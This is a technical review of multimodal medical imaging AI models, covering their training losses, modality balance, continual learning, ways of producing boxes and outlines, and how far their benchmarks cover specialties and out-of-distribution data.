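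A network that gave every image the same list would always produce agreement between views, but it would be useless. Silva and colleagues prevented this collapse by comparing views with random blocks of the memory. With blocks of 4,096 consecutively stored items, the network recognised 0.1% of test photographs, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. With random blocks of the same size, it recognised 71.2%. Accuracy rose with the size of the memory up to 65,536 items and then levelled off.

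Those tests used everyday photographs, and medical images may need different settings, especially for the random changes. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if a crop removes its tail, but a crop of an X-ray may remove the only nodule. Training then pushes the encoder to produce similar outputs for views with and without the nodule, which could make it less sensitive to small findings. Shifting the colours of a skin photograph or a stained slide carries a similar risk, because colour can matter to the diagnosis.

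### Matching images with text

Text usually names the finding, which an image-only loss never does. BiomedCLIP's developers used 15 million images and captions from scientific articles to train an image encoder and a text encoder together. The chest CT model CT-CLIP works on the same principle. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Forging a Dynamic Memory*, who build on BiomedCLIP, describe the calculation. The software takes a batch of B image–text pairs, computes the similarity s(i,j) of every image i with every text j, and lowers this loss:

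Loss = −Σi [ log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σj exp(s(i,j)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σj exp(s(j,i)/τ) ) ]

The first term is small when each image is much closer to its own text than to the other texts, and the second is small when each text is much closer to its own image than to the other images. If an image has a similarity of 0.5 with its own text and 0.3 and 0.1 with the other two, and τ is 0.1, its own text gets a share of 0.87 and the image adds 0.14 to the first term.

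MedSigLIP is a fine-tuned version of SigLIP, a general-purpose encoder trained with a related loss. SigLIP's loss treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question, instead of comparing the possible captions for an image against one another. A batch of 1,000 pairs therefore gives 1,000 combinations that match and 999,000 that do not.

Both losses count every other caption in the batch as wrong, which is often untrue in medicine. Two patients with healthy lungs may have almost identical reports, yet training still pushes each X-ray away from the other patient's report.

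Mixing modalities can also make the exercise too easy. Chen and colleagues point out that medical images fall into tight clusters. Two chest X-rays look very much alike but have little in common with a tissue slide. In a mixed batch, many of the wrong captions will describe another kind of image, and the network can rule them out without learning anything about disease.

### Training a language model on images and text

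The software trains a vision-language model to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the image tokens and all the text before it:

Loss = −Σt log p( w(t) | images, w(1), …, w(t−1) )

If a report reads "small left effusion" and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 after "small", that word adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.9 would add only 0.11.

Google trained the first MedGemma in stages. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the team had to readapt the language model to the fine-tuned encoder, using a data mix in which medical images had a 10% weight. For MedGemma 1.5, Google froze the encoder and continued training on the original mix and new medical data, including 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system and 335,825 whole tissue slides with their written diagnoses.

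The next step was distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model. The teacher here is a finished model, unlike the running average used in MerMED-FM. A written report gives only one correct next word, but a teacher can give "nodule" a probability of 0.6, "mass" 0.3 and "opacity" 0.1, so the student also learns which alternatives are reasonable. The loss has the same form as MerMED-FM's, with possible next tokens in place of stored images. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, so the software samples 256 of them at each position, favouring those to which the teacher assigns higher probabilities.

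According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google used a large general teacher model along with additional teachers it had trained on its CT, MRI and tissue-slide collections. Some of the generalist model's skill with scans may therefore come from models with much narrower training, and it can also inherit their systematic mistakes.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With the first MedGemma, Google had found that reinforcement learning generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning on image tasks. For tissue slides, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It is easy to compute but can miss a serious error. "Evidence of carcinoma" scores 0.86 out of 1 against "no evidence of carcinoma", which means the opposite. MedGemma 1.5's result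 on slides rose from 2.2 to 49.4 out of 100, but Google also used ROUGE-L to measure it, so some of the gain may come from learning how pathologists phrase their diagnoses.

### Interference, forgetting and the mix of images

Whichever loss developers choose, training on any modality adjusts the same weights. Modalities can therefore interfere with each other during training, and later training can reduce performance on modalities learned earlier.

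An artificial example with a single weight, w, illustrates both problems. Suppose the X-ray loss is (w − 1)² and the retina loss is (w + 1)², so the X-ray loss is lowest when w is 1 and the retina loss is lowest when w is −1.

| Training | Final w | X-ray loss | Retina loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both together, in equal numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together, three X-rays per retina | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
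| X-rays first, then retinas only | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Training on both modalities together produces a compromise that favors the more common one. If the network is trained on one and then the other, it loses what it learned from the first. Real networks have millions of weights and can use different ones for different images, so the conflict is usually much less severe. But a small network trained on many modalities has fewer weights to divide among them.

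MerMED-FM's training images were far from evenly spread.

| Modality | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue patches | 1,017,712 | 30.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 713,931 | 21.5% |
| Skin images | 401,059 | 12.1% |
| Ultrasound frames | 389,885 | 11.7% |
| Retinal photographs | 333,700 | 10.0% |
| CT slices | 292,353 | 8.8% |
| Retinal OCT slices | 176,719 | 5.3% |

If the software drew images at random, a batch of 1,024 would contain about 313 tissue patches and 54 slices from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce a cross-section of the retina. Zhou and colleagues instead used balanced sampling, which gives each modality and specialty equal representation in every batch. An even split among the seven modalities would be about 146 images each.

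An even split between imaging types repeats images from the smaller sets more often, so each OCT slice comes up nearly six times as often as each tissue patch. The random crops and colour changes vary the repeated images, but they can't add patients or diseases missing from the collection. Image counts can also overstate variety, since neighbouring slices from one scan look nearly the same.

Zhou and colleagues also say that the memory prevents forgetting. But if each image adds one entry, its 65,536 entries cover only the last 64 batches. Balanced sampling probably does more to prevent forgetting, because the network keeps training on images from every modality.

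Google protected MedGemma's general abilities by fine-tuning the image encoder mostly on SigLIP's original training data, with medical image-text pairs given a weight of only 2%. The medical data included 32.6 million tissue patches and about 635,000 images of all other kinds. If the software sampled these images in proportion to their numbers, only about one training example in 2,600 was a medical image other than a tissue patch.

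### Learning one dataset after another

Developers cannot always train on old and new data together, because a hospital may not be allowed to share its images and retraining from scratch is expensive. The alternative is continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks one at a time. Chen and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on nine datasets in turn, three each of X-rays, tissue images and retinal photographs. They tried one order that finished each modality before starting the next, and an alphabetical order that switched between modalities. Their method, PRIMED, is designed to reduce how much the model forgets about earlier tasks.

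| Average accuracy at the end | Grouped by modality | Alphabetical |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| A separate copy for each dataset | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| One copy, no protection | 70.8% | 58.6% |
| One copy with PRIMED | 82.1% | 81.2% |

The supplement to the version of *Forging a Dynamic Memory* (2026) presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, breaks these averages down by dataset. A separate copy of the model graded diabetic retinopathy correctly in 78.3% of photographs. In the alphabetical sequence without protection, accuracy on this task fell to 17.3% after training on four more datasets. That is below the 62.3% the model achieved with no fine-tuning, and slightly worse than picking one of the five grades at random. With PRIMED, accuracy ended at 68.6%.

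PRIMED makes up for the missing old data with a library of 18 million images and captions from scientific articles. Before each new task, the software searches the library with about 3,000 general medical queries, plus the labels from earlier tasks. Three additions to the training loss then use the retrieved pairs:

- The previous version of the network acts as a teacher, and the new version learns to reproduce its pattern of similarities between images and captions.
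- The image–text matching loss keeps each retrieved image close to its own caption.
- A penalty discourages large changes to the weights that matter most for the other two additions.

Removing the teacher cut final accuracy in the grouped sequence from 82.1% to 77.1%. Removing either of the other additions left final accuracy about the same or slightly higher, but the model did worse on datasets it had not yet been trained on.

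Another approach is to generate artificial images of earlier tasks and train on those. In *EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, Harit, Prew and colleagues combined this with a penalty on changing important weights. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.851 on chest X-rays, against 0.869 with joint training. Both methods come fairly close to their reference points, but a hospital that needs the best result on one task would still lose some performance.

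### What MedGemma 1.5 gained and lost

Google's own scores suggest a similar trade-off in a much larger model. The table compares the two 4-billion-weight versions on some of the tests where results changed.

| Test | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in MRI volumes (accuracy) | 51.3 | 64.7 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy (accuracy) | 64.9 | 76.8 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions (accuracy) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
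| SLAKE, questions about scans and X-rays (word overlap) | 72.3 | 59.8 |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts (accuracy) | 73.4 | 67.6 |
| VQA-RAD, questions about radiology images (word overlap) | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| Three findings on chest X-rays (F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) | 50.1 | 48.4 |

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* reports "minor regressions" on older tests such as SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which it describes as a trade-off of expanding the model's abilities. It adds that these tests have weaknesses, because they score answers by word overlap and their reference answers do not follow a standard form. Developers who need top performance on a narrow task can fine-tune the model for it.

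The criticism of the tests is partly fair, because a correct answer in a full sentence can score worse than the same answer in one word. A change of style could therefore lower the score without any loss of skill. But 12.5 points is a large drop to call minor, and both versions were scored the same way. The criticism also does not apply to PubMedQA, where answers are either right or wrong. The drop there was 29 of 500 questions, which is about as large a drop as chance could plausibly produce.

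Because the image encoder was frozen, MedGemma 1.5 gets the same information from a single picture as its predecessor did. The lower scores must therefore come from the language model or from the prompts, which Google also changed. The report says that rewording a prompt sometimes had a significant effect on results. Without a test of both versions on the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to forgetting.

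Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the smaller MedGemma 2 model scores 82.3% on MedQA exam questions, up from 69.1%. The previous version also improved on MedQA but did worse on SLAKE and PubMedQA, so the new result gives little indication of whether those two scores have recovered.

### Does training on other specialties help?

Interference and forgetting are drawbacks of training on many imaging types, and the promised benefit is that learning from one type improves performance on another. To test this directly, researchers could train the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on MerMED-FM's 176,719 OCT slices alone and once on those slices plus the rest of its training images. They would then fine-tune both versions on the same retinal task. A third version, trained with everyday photographs in place of the other medical images, would show whether any improvement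 depends on the variety of medical images or whether any extra images would help as much.

There is little direct evidence of this kind. Zhou and colleagues compared MerMED-FM with models from other teams, but those models differ from it in training data and method as well as in breadth. MerMED-FM's average AUROC was 0.935, and DINO, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, scored 0.933, so most of the performance on those tests may not depend on medical pretraining. Comparing MedGemma 1 with 1.5 does not settle the question either, because Google changed the data, the teachers and the prompts at the same time.

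*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares broad and narrow training data for encoders that learn by helping a language model predict text. An encoder pretrained on 300,000 varied medical image–text pairs scored higher than one pretrained on chest X-rays, by 4.79 percentage points on VQA-RAD and 3.65 on SLAKE. But the varied collection was also larger. Both tests include images of the head and abdomen, so the broader encoder may have scored higher because it had seen more of the kinds of image in the test. To show that specialties help each other, it would have to do better on chest X-rays than an encoder trained on an equal number of chest X-rays.

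MedGemma 1.5's score for grading retinopathy rose by 11.9 points, although Google's list of added training data contains no new eye images. Training on other specialties may not explain the gain, because the 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma 1 already scored 75.3 with the same encoder design and without the new scans and slides. The smaller model's language component probably limited its score, and better distillation or prompts could have fixed that without data from other specialties.

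The PRIMED experiments offer a small hint that training one network on many datasets can improve accuracy. On eight of the nine datasets, the single network ended up less accurate than a copy fine-tuned for that dataset alone, in both training orders. The exception was retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early, where it scored 81.8% and 81.2% against 79.9% for the separate copy. Earlier training should help most here, because this dataset was by far the smallest, with 1,533 images, and the network had already trained on two larger sets of retinal photographs. However, the benefit may have come from within ophthalmology rather than from other specialties. With so few images, a gain of one or two points could also reflect different results on only a handful of test photographs.

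## How one model performs many clinical tasks

A trained encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, but a doctor needs a usable answer. Suppose a doctor looks at a chest image and asks, "Is there a nodule, and where?" A probability is enough for the first part. The answer to the second could be a phrase in a report, such as "right upper lobe", or a box, which takes four numbers on a flat image. It could also be an exact outline, which takes a yes or no for every pixel, or for every voxel (a small block of the volume) in a CT scan.

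Developers have four main ways to get all of these answers from one system. They can fine-tune a new output layer for each task, train the model to write everything as text, let a language model pass requests to vision modules, or combine a generalist model with specialist models.

### A new output layer for each task

The simplest output layer multiplies each number from the encoder by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

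p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Here z is the encoder's list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probability of a nodule is 0.88 if the part in the inner brackets equals 2, and 0.12 if it equals −2. Fine-tuning sets the weights using images that doctors have labelled as showing a nodule or not. MerMED-FM uses this design. *MedImageInsight* presents a similar encoder for X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, tissue slides, and images of the skin, eye and breast. Its lists can also be used to search for past cases with similar lists.

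To predict a box, the model needs a layer with four outputs, while predicting an outline requires a larger addition called a decoder. The decoder combines the encoder's coarse summary with finer detail from the encoder's earlier stages and computes a probability for every pixel or voxel. The U-Net is a common design.

Small lesions make decoders hard to train. A 6 mm nodule fills about one part in 430,000 of a chest scan measuring 350 by 350 by 400 mm, so a decoder that marked every voxel as healthy would be right more than 99.999% of the time. Developers therefore often add a loss based on the Dice score:

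Dice = 2 × (voxels in both outlines) / (voxels in the predicted outline + voxels in the true outline)

A decoder that marks nothing scores 0. One that marks half of the nodule and no healthy tissue scores 0.67.

For the doctor's request, this design needs at least two additions: one to estimate whether a nodule is present and a decoder to outline it. If developers train the two separately, their outputs can disagree. The first might put the probability of a nodule at 0.2 while the decoder outlines one, and someone has to decide in advance what the software will show. Neither addition can report a collapsed lung in the same image. The decoder also needs training images with the nodules outlined by hand, which takes much longer than marking whether a nodule is present, so broad pretraining saves less work on locating nodules than it might seem.

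### Everything written as text

Google's Med-PaLM M, from 2023, dispensed with separate output layers. One set of weights handled every task, and the model wrote every answer as text. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* describes the system along with MultiMedBench, the benchmark that Google assembled to train and test it. MultiMedBench has 14 tasks from 12 public datasets, with more than a million examples:

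- three sets of multiple-choice questions, from medical exams and research abstracts
- summarising the findings in radiology reports
- three sets of questions about medical images
- writing chest X-ray reports
- five image classification tasks, covering chest X-rays, skin lesions and mammograms
- finding genetic variants in DNA data arranged as a picture

The prompt specified the task. For skin lesions, it began with an instruction to classify the lesion using the patient's history. The next part was a worked example containing another patient's history and the correct diagnosis, with a text placeholder in place of the photograph. This showed the model the answer format without the extra computation needed to process a second image. The prompt then gave the new patient's photograph and history, in one case for a 39-year-old with a raised, growing lesion on the neck, and an instruction to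 choose the most likely of six lettered diagnoses. Google used the same weights to generate chest X-ray reports by changing the image and the wording. The X-ray prompt listed what to describe, from tubes and fractures to heart size, and included the reason for the examination.

Google made three versions of Med-PaLM M, with 12, 84 and 562 billion weights, by fine-tuning PaLM-E, a general-purpose model it had first built for robots. The table compares some of Med-PaLM M's results with the best earlier ones and with PaLM-E's results before medical training.

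| Task and measure (%) | Best earlier result | PaLM-E (84 billion) | Med-PaLM M (best size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions, accuracy | 86.5 | 28.8 | 69.7 |
| SLAKE image questions, word overlap (F1) | 78.1 | 24.5 | 89.3 |
| Chest X-ray reports, 14 findings (F1) | 44.2 | 15.4 | 53.6 |
| Chest X-ray reports, shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 29.6 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Five chest X-ray conditions, AUROC | 81.3 | 51.5 | 79.1 |
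| Mammogram grading, AUROC | 64.5 | 51.5 | 71.8 |

Med-PaLM M beat the best earlier result on five of the 12 tasks where a comparison was possible, and it beat PaLM-E on all 14 tasks. Four radiologists also compared its chest X-ray findings with those of the original radiologists in 246 cases, and preferred the model's findings in up to 40.5% of them.

These results were strong evidence that a single network could learn very different tasks, but weaker evidence for the flexibility Moor and colleagues had hoped for, because the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases and used the same style of prompt. The last column shows the best score from the three model sizes in each row. The SLAKE score came from the 84-billion-parameter version and the MedQA score from the largest, so no single set of weights achieved every result in the column.

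Making the language model bigger mainly improved performance on language tasks. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 29% to 46% to 70% across the three sizes, but image classification stopped improving after the second. Google suggested that the image encoder limited image performance, since the two larger versions used the same one.

None of Med-PaLM M's 14 tasks required it to draw a box or an outline. If a doctor asked where a nodule was, the model would answer with a phrase. It might also miss the nodule, because Google shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. On an X-ray 430 mm tall, each pixel would cover about 1.9 mm, and a 6 mm nodule would be about three pixels wide.

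Some later models write box coordinates as text. Developers can make the training examples by rewriting existing annotations as questions and answers. According to PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, a dataset for a model called RadVLM contains more than a million examples made this way from chest X-ray reports, labels and boxes. Such a dataset might pair an X-ray and the question "Where is the nodule?" with an answer that gives the box's left, top, right and bottom edges as 612, 240, 642 and 270.

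When a model writes numbers as text, the usual language-model loss does not measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. It depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the left edge of a box should be 612, a model that favours 912 gets the same loss as one that favours 613, provided both give the correct tokens the same probability. A box layer can instead be trained with a loss that grows with the distance from the right answer.

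Placing a box precisely matters more for small findings. A common score is calculated by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box 30 pixels wide and 30 tall is off by 10 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the score is 0.29. The same error on a box 400 pixels wide and 400 tall, such as one around a heart, gives 0.91.

The order in which a model writes its answer can also cause errors. A language model computes each token from the ones before it, so if it starts with a wrong "yes", it will probably then give coordinates for a box around a nodule that does not exist. The box makes the false finding more convincing. Mehmood and colleagues report that most vision-language models cannot reliably tie their statements to specific parts of an image. They add that an attention map or a written rationale does not prove how a model reached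 its answer. The same caution should apply to a box that the model writes after its diagnosis.

Exact outlines are awkward to write as text. Outlining a liver with 30 points on each of 150 slices would take 9,000 coordinates, and an error in any of them would distort part of the outline.

### A language model that hands over to vision modules

MedVersa produces text for tasks that suit it and uses separate modules to produce boxes and outlines. The Rajpurkar Lab announced the model's publication in *NEJM AI* in its *LAB ACTIVITY* news on 5 March 2026. According to the lab, MedVersa outperformed specialist systems in classification, detection and reporting, and radiologists judged its chest X-ray reports clinically equivalent to human-written ones 64% of the time.

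MedVersa has one encoder for 2D images and another for 3D volumes. A small adapter turns the encoder's output into tokens, which the language model processes together with the request. The language model itself writes diagnoses, reports, answers to questions about an image and comparisons of two visits. If the request calls for a box or an outline, the language model includes a special marker in its answer that starts a separate module. Detection, 2D outlining and 3D outlining each have their own marker and module.

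When the language model writes the marker, it also computes a long list of numbers that reflects both the image and the request. The detection module turns this list directly into box coordinates. The two outlining modules are U-Nets, and the software adds the list to their intermediate results, which steers them towards the structure the user named. The developers tried more elaborate ways of connecting the language model to the modules and found that simple ones worked better.

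They trained the language model and the modules together. For detection, the software randomly chose up to nine findings and gave the model their names. After each name, the model had to write either a marker meaning "absent" or the detection marker. Each training batch contained only one task and one modality so that the software could apply the right loss: the usual text loss for written answers, a distance-based loss for boxes and a Dice-based loss for outlines.

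On a chest X-ray, the language model therefore answers "is there a nodule" by choosing between two markers. If it wrongly chooses "absent", the detection module never runs, so it cannot correct the mistake. The training for outlines had no "absent" marker. The software named one structure, and the model learned to always reply that its module would produce the outline. If a doctor asks for the outline of a nodule in a healthy lung, only the module can prevent a false finding, by returning an empty outline. Some text-guided systems can identify requests for objects that are not in the image, including Microsoft's *MedImageParse*, which detects and outlines objects in nine modalities.

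MedVersa's training data limit what it can locate. The preprint version drew on ten public datasets, six of them for training. The developers counted tens of millions of training instances, but many were probably separate annotations of the same images. One dataset has 8.4 million boxes on about 236,000 chest X-rays. Four of the six training datasets consist of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, with different additions: reports, boxes, questions and answers, and outlines of the lungs and heart. The other two contain 10,015 skin images and 991 abdominal CT scans with outlines of the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas.

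The boxes mark 36 anatomical structures rather than individual lesions. To train MedVersa to locate a finding, the developers used the box around the structure that the report linked to that finding. For a nodule, the model would therefore learn to box a whole region of the lung. They tested detection on another hospital's X-rays, using 577 boxes for four conditions that did not include nodules.

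This version was not trained to outline nodules on CT. It also shrinks each scan to 192 by 192 by 64 voxels, so a 6 mm nodule in a chest scan measuring 350 by 350 by 400 mm would be about three voxels wide and one deep.

A better module could remove these limits without changing the overall design. *VoxTell* (2025) presents a model that turns text, from a single word to a full clinical sentence, into a 3D outline. It was trained on more than 62,000 CT, MRI and PET volumes covering over 1,000 anatomical structures and diseases. A language model could send VoxTell a phrase such as "nodule in the right upper lobe". This would make VoxTell easier to connect than MedVersa's own modules, which depend on the language model's internal numbers and need joint training. But VoxTell would receive only the phrase, without anything else the language model had computed from the image or the patient's history.

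More suitable training data are also becoming available. In May 2026, Rajpurkar Lab launched a public challenge with 3,492 chest CT scans. Experts had linked free-text findings in 14 categories of abnormality to 3D outlines on the scans.

Choosing the right module is a separate skill that demonstrations do not always test. Sample code on *MedVersa*'s Hugging Face page supplies the modality and task name along with the prompt. A result from such code is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a doctor's free-form request without those labels.

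### Generalist models working with specialist models

A generalist model can also draw on specialist models that already do a narrow job well. He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *GSCo* with MedDr, a generalist model with 40 billion weights. They fine-tuned ten small image networks separately on each of 20 diagnosis datasets, producing 200 specialist models.

The specialist models help MedDr in two ways. In the first, the software runs them on the new image and adds their diagnoses to MedDr's prompt. In the second, it uses a specialist model's encoder to find the five most similar images in the training data and adds their labels to the prompt. MedDr then makes the final diagnosis from the image and this added information.

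On nine datasets, the specialist diagnoses raised MedDr's average score by 0.203 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similar cases raised it by 0.207. These are large gains, but MedDr alone is an easy baseline, because the specialist models had trained on each dataset and MedDr often had not. A simple vote among the specialist models is a tougher comparison. Across all 20 datasets, the combined system ranked higher overall than the vote and every individual specialist model. The vote did worst on tasks where an image can have several diagnoses.

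MedDr apparently did more than copy the specialist models' answers or the labels of retrieved cases. On one microscope image of colon tissue, half of the specialist models answered "positive" and half "negative", and MedDr correctly answered "negative". On a healthy chest X-ray, MedDr answered "normal" even though most of the retrieved cases showed pneumonia. He and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not indicate how often MedDr answers correctly when the information it receives is wrong or conflicting. Another generalist model, Med-Flamingo, did no better with retrieved cases than a vote among their labels, and its reports often reworded or copied the retrieved ones.

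He and colleagues call 12 of the 20 datasets "out-of-domain", meaning only that MedDr had not trained on them. The specialist models had, so these datasets did not test the whole system out of distribution. The experiments support the narrower but still useful claim that a hospital with some labelled images could train small models on one consumer graphics card and use them to improve a large model it cannot afford to retrain.

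The combined system could answer only the first half of the doctor's request, because its specialist models produce diagnoses but not locations. It also needs a specialist model for nodules in that kind of image. Consulting ten specialist models protects less against error than one might expect, because they all learned from the same images and may make the same mistakes.

### Specialist training inside the model

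Specialist models can also contribute during training, rather than when the doctor asks a question. *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes SuG, a model that learns to outline organs and tumours while it learns to match CT scans with reports. SuG handles only CT, so despite its name it is not a generalist model in the medical sense. However, its experiments isolate the effect of specialist help better than GSCo's do.

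SuG has one encoder and a decoder with three outputs. The first outlines organs, the second outlines particular types of tumour, and the third outlines lesions of any type. Doctors had marked lesions only in certain organs, so Zhang and colleagues left the other organs out of the loss for the third output to avoid teaching the model to treat unmarked lesions as healthy tissue.

The organ outlines then help the model learn from reports. For example, the software averages the encoder's numbers within the liver and trains the model to match that average with the part of the report about the liver. This is a much narrower comparison than in CT-CLIP, which matches a whole scan with a whole report.

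The last step trains the model to base its answer on the right place. For each position q in the scan, the software computes how well the image there matches a description of a lesion:

α(q) = σ(h · f(q))

Here f(q) is the encoder's list of numbers at that position, h is the list for the description, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Together these values form a heat map. Training pushes them towards 1 inside the lesion's outline and towards 0 outside it.

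Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured the AUROC for diagnosis, given here out of 100.

| Version of the model | General diseases | Four tumour types with outlines | Localised lesions without outlines of their own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and reports only | 80.2 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| With specialist outlining | 84.7 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| With features combined from several scales | 87.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
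| Full model, with heat-map training | 89.5 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

The last column is the most encouraging, because the model improved even on lesion types that nobody had outlined for it. Some of the gain in the second row may come from the extra scans and labels. But Zhang and colleagues adapted three other methods to use both reports and outlines, and those scored 85.8 to 86.7 on the test set, compared with 90.1 for SuG, so how the model used the outlines probably mattered too.

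The effect on location was larger. With only scans and reports, the heat map separated tumour from other tissue with an AUROC of 47.0, slightly worse than guessing. For stomach tumours, it tended to highlight the contents of the stomach instead of the thickened wall. Specialist outlining raised the AUROC to 61.2, and the full model reached 90.8. A measure that penalises highlighting healthy tissue more heavily rose from 13.1 to only 59.5, so many highlighted voxels were probably still outside the tumour. These figures cover the four tumour types with outlines. For other lesions, the evidence on location is a set of example images.

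SuG also detected the four tumours better than nnU-Net, a widely used specialist model for outlining. On one test set, SuG's average AUROC was 93.7 against nnU-Net's 80.0, but SuG had trained on reports from the same collection. On the collection that supplied the tumour outlines, the scores were closer, at 96.1 and 94.7.

To answer the doctor's request, the chest version of SuG first checks for a nodule as CT-CLIP would, by comparing the scan with a "present" sentence and an "absent" sentence. It then uses the "present" sentence to produce a heat map. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the heat map into an outline. A low cut-off will include healthy tissue, while a high one may remove a faint nodule. The organ outlines can also cause errors. If the model draws the edge of the lung slightly too far in, the software leaves a nodule against the chest wall out of the average that it compares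 with the two sentences.

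## Which specialties and tasks the tests cover

A generalist model can accept almost any medical image, so the tests its developers ran are a better guide to what it does well than its list of inputs. For a given specialty, the developers may have trained the model on such images without reporting a test. If they did test it, they may have used familiar data (new images from a source that also supplied images for training or fine-tuning) or run an out-of-distribution test (on data from an entirely new source).

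### Four systems, specialty by specialty

The table gives the highest of these levels that Med-PaLM M, the first MedGemma, MerMED-FM and XMedGPT each reached. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes XMedGPT, a vision-language model with 8 billion weights. A dash means that the developers name neither a test nor a dedicated training set. The Med-PaLM M column covers only MultiMedBench, the benchmark in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*.

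| Images | Med-PaLM M | MedGemma 1 | MerMED-FM | XMedGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Familiar | Out of distribution | Familiar | Familiar |
| CT or MRI | Familiar (questions) | Familiar (questions) | Familiar (CT only) | Out of distribution |
| Kidney and prostate | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | In training; no scan tested | Out of distribution |
| Mammograms | Familiar | – | – | Familiar |
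| Ultrasound | – | – | Familiar (breast only) | Familiar |
| Tissue slides | Familiar (questions) | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Eye | – | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Skin | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Endoscopy | – | – | – | Familiar |

Only chest X-rays and CT or MRI scans have an out-of-distribution test here, and in each case only one system has it.

Sellergren and colleagues mark two of MedGemma's image-classification test sets as out-of-distribution, and both consist of chest X-rays. One has 668 images and covers five findings, such as an enlarged heart. The other has 1,962 images and covers three: lung opacity, collapsed lung and fracture. An independent leaderboard has also scored MedGemma's reports on chest X-ray collections that the model had not trained on. The skin, tissue and eye tests use collections that also supplied training data, and the eye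 test covers only diabetic retinopathy grading.

Sellergren and colleagues also tested MedGemma on three datasets that were new to it: X-rays of collapsed lungs, patches of bowel tissue and skin lesions. They fine-tuned the model on each dataset before testing it, so the results measure how well it adapts, not how well it works in an unfamiliar clinic.

The gap between label and tests is wider for MerMED-FM. Zhou and colleagues say that its training images span more than ten specialties, but they then list mostly organs, such as the spleen and gallbladder. A later list names ten fields, including urology, gynaecology and nephrology. The training images include many ultrasound frames, yet all three ultrasound tests cover breast cancer. Two of the four public CT tests cover lung cancer, and the other two cover COVID-19. A fifth CT test, from hospitals in Singapore, covers liver lesions. Zhou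 and colleagues argue for a single model using the example of a patient with both eye and kidney disease, but the tests cover only the eye disease, because none of them uses a kidney scan.

Eye images, by contrast, account for 15 of the 35 tests in their results, which may be partly because several of the researchers work at eye institutes. Even in this well-covered specialty, performance can vary widely between datasets. MerMED-FM's AUROC for diabetic retinopathy was 0.918 on one public set of retinal photographs, 0.870 on another and 0.768 on a third. An overall score for one organ can also hide poor performance on a particular condition. On the Singapore liver scans, the AUROC was 0.916 overall but 0.644 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.76) for focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth.

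None of MerMED-FM's tests is strictly out-of-distribution, because the team fine-tuned the model on each task's own training data. But the Singapore images add variety in patients and equipment that the curated public sets may lack.

XMedGPT has the broadest out-of-distribution test of the four. Yang and colleagues ran it without further fine-tuning on 11,530 cases from a hospital in Guangzhou, covering nine common cancers, bleeding in the brain and blood clots in the lungs. They used an overlap score from 0 to 1 to compare how accurately it located lesions there and on familiar data. At the hospital, the score was 0.19 lower on average and 0.44 lower for lung clots, but it was higher for brain bleeds and pancreatic cancer. That pattern would have been hard to predict from the tests on familiar data. The test covered only one hospital, and the results don't show how the model performs on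 skin, eye or tissue images.

The familiar tests are also less varied than they appear in the table, because developers reuse the same public datasets. Med-PaLM M, MerMED-FM and XMedGPT were all tested on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photos of skin lesions. BreastMNIST, an ultrasound dataset in XMedGPT's tests, is a lower-resolution copy of one of MerMED-FM's three breast datasets.

### What the broad benchmarks contain

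Yang and colleagues say they tested XMedGPT on 347 datasets covering 40 modalities. That total equals the 284 datasets in the GMAI-MMBench benchmark plus the 42 in OmniMedVQA and 21 others. If they counted this way, 94% of the datasets come from those two benchmarks, which are both collections of multiple-choice questions. Three of the other 21 contain slices of the same CT scans, cut in three directions. The paper's discussion section gives different figures of 38 benchmarks and 18 modalities.

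GMAI-MMBench has about 26,000 questions on 18 clinical tasks from 18 hospital departments, according to the survey *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025). Its developers took labelled images from existing datasets, standardised the labels and turned them into questions, an average of roughly 90 per dataset. They also arranged the labels in a tree so that users can select the questions for one department or modality. Results can therefore be reported by specialty, but a single average over all the questions hides differences between specialties.

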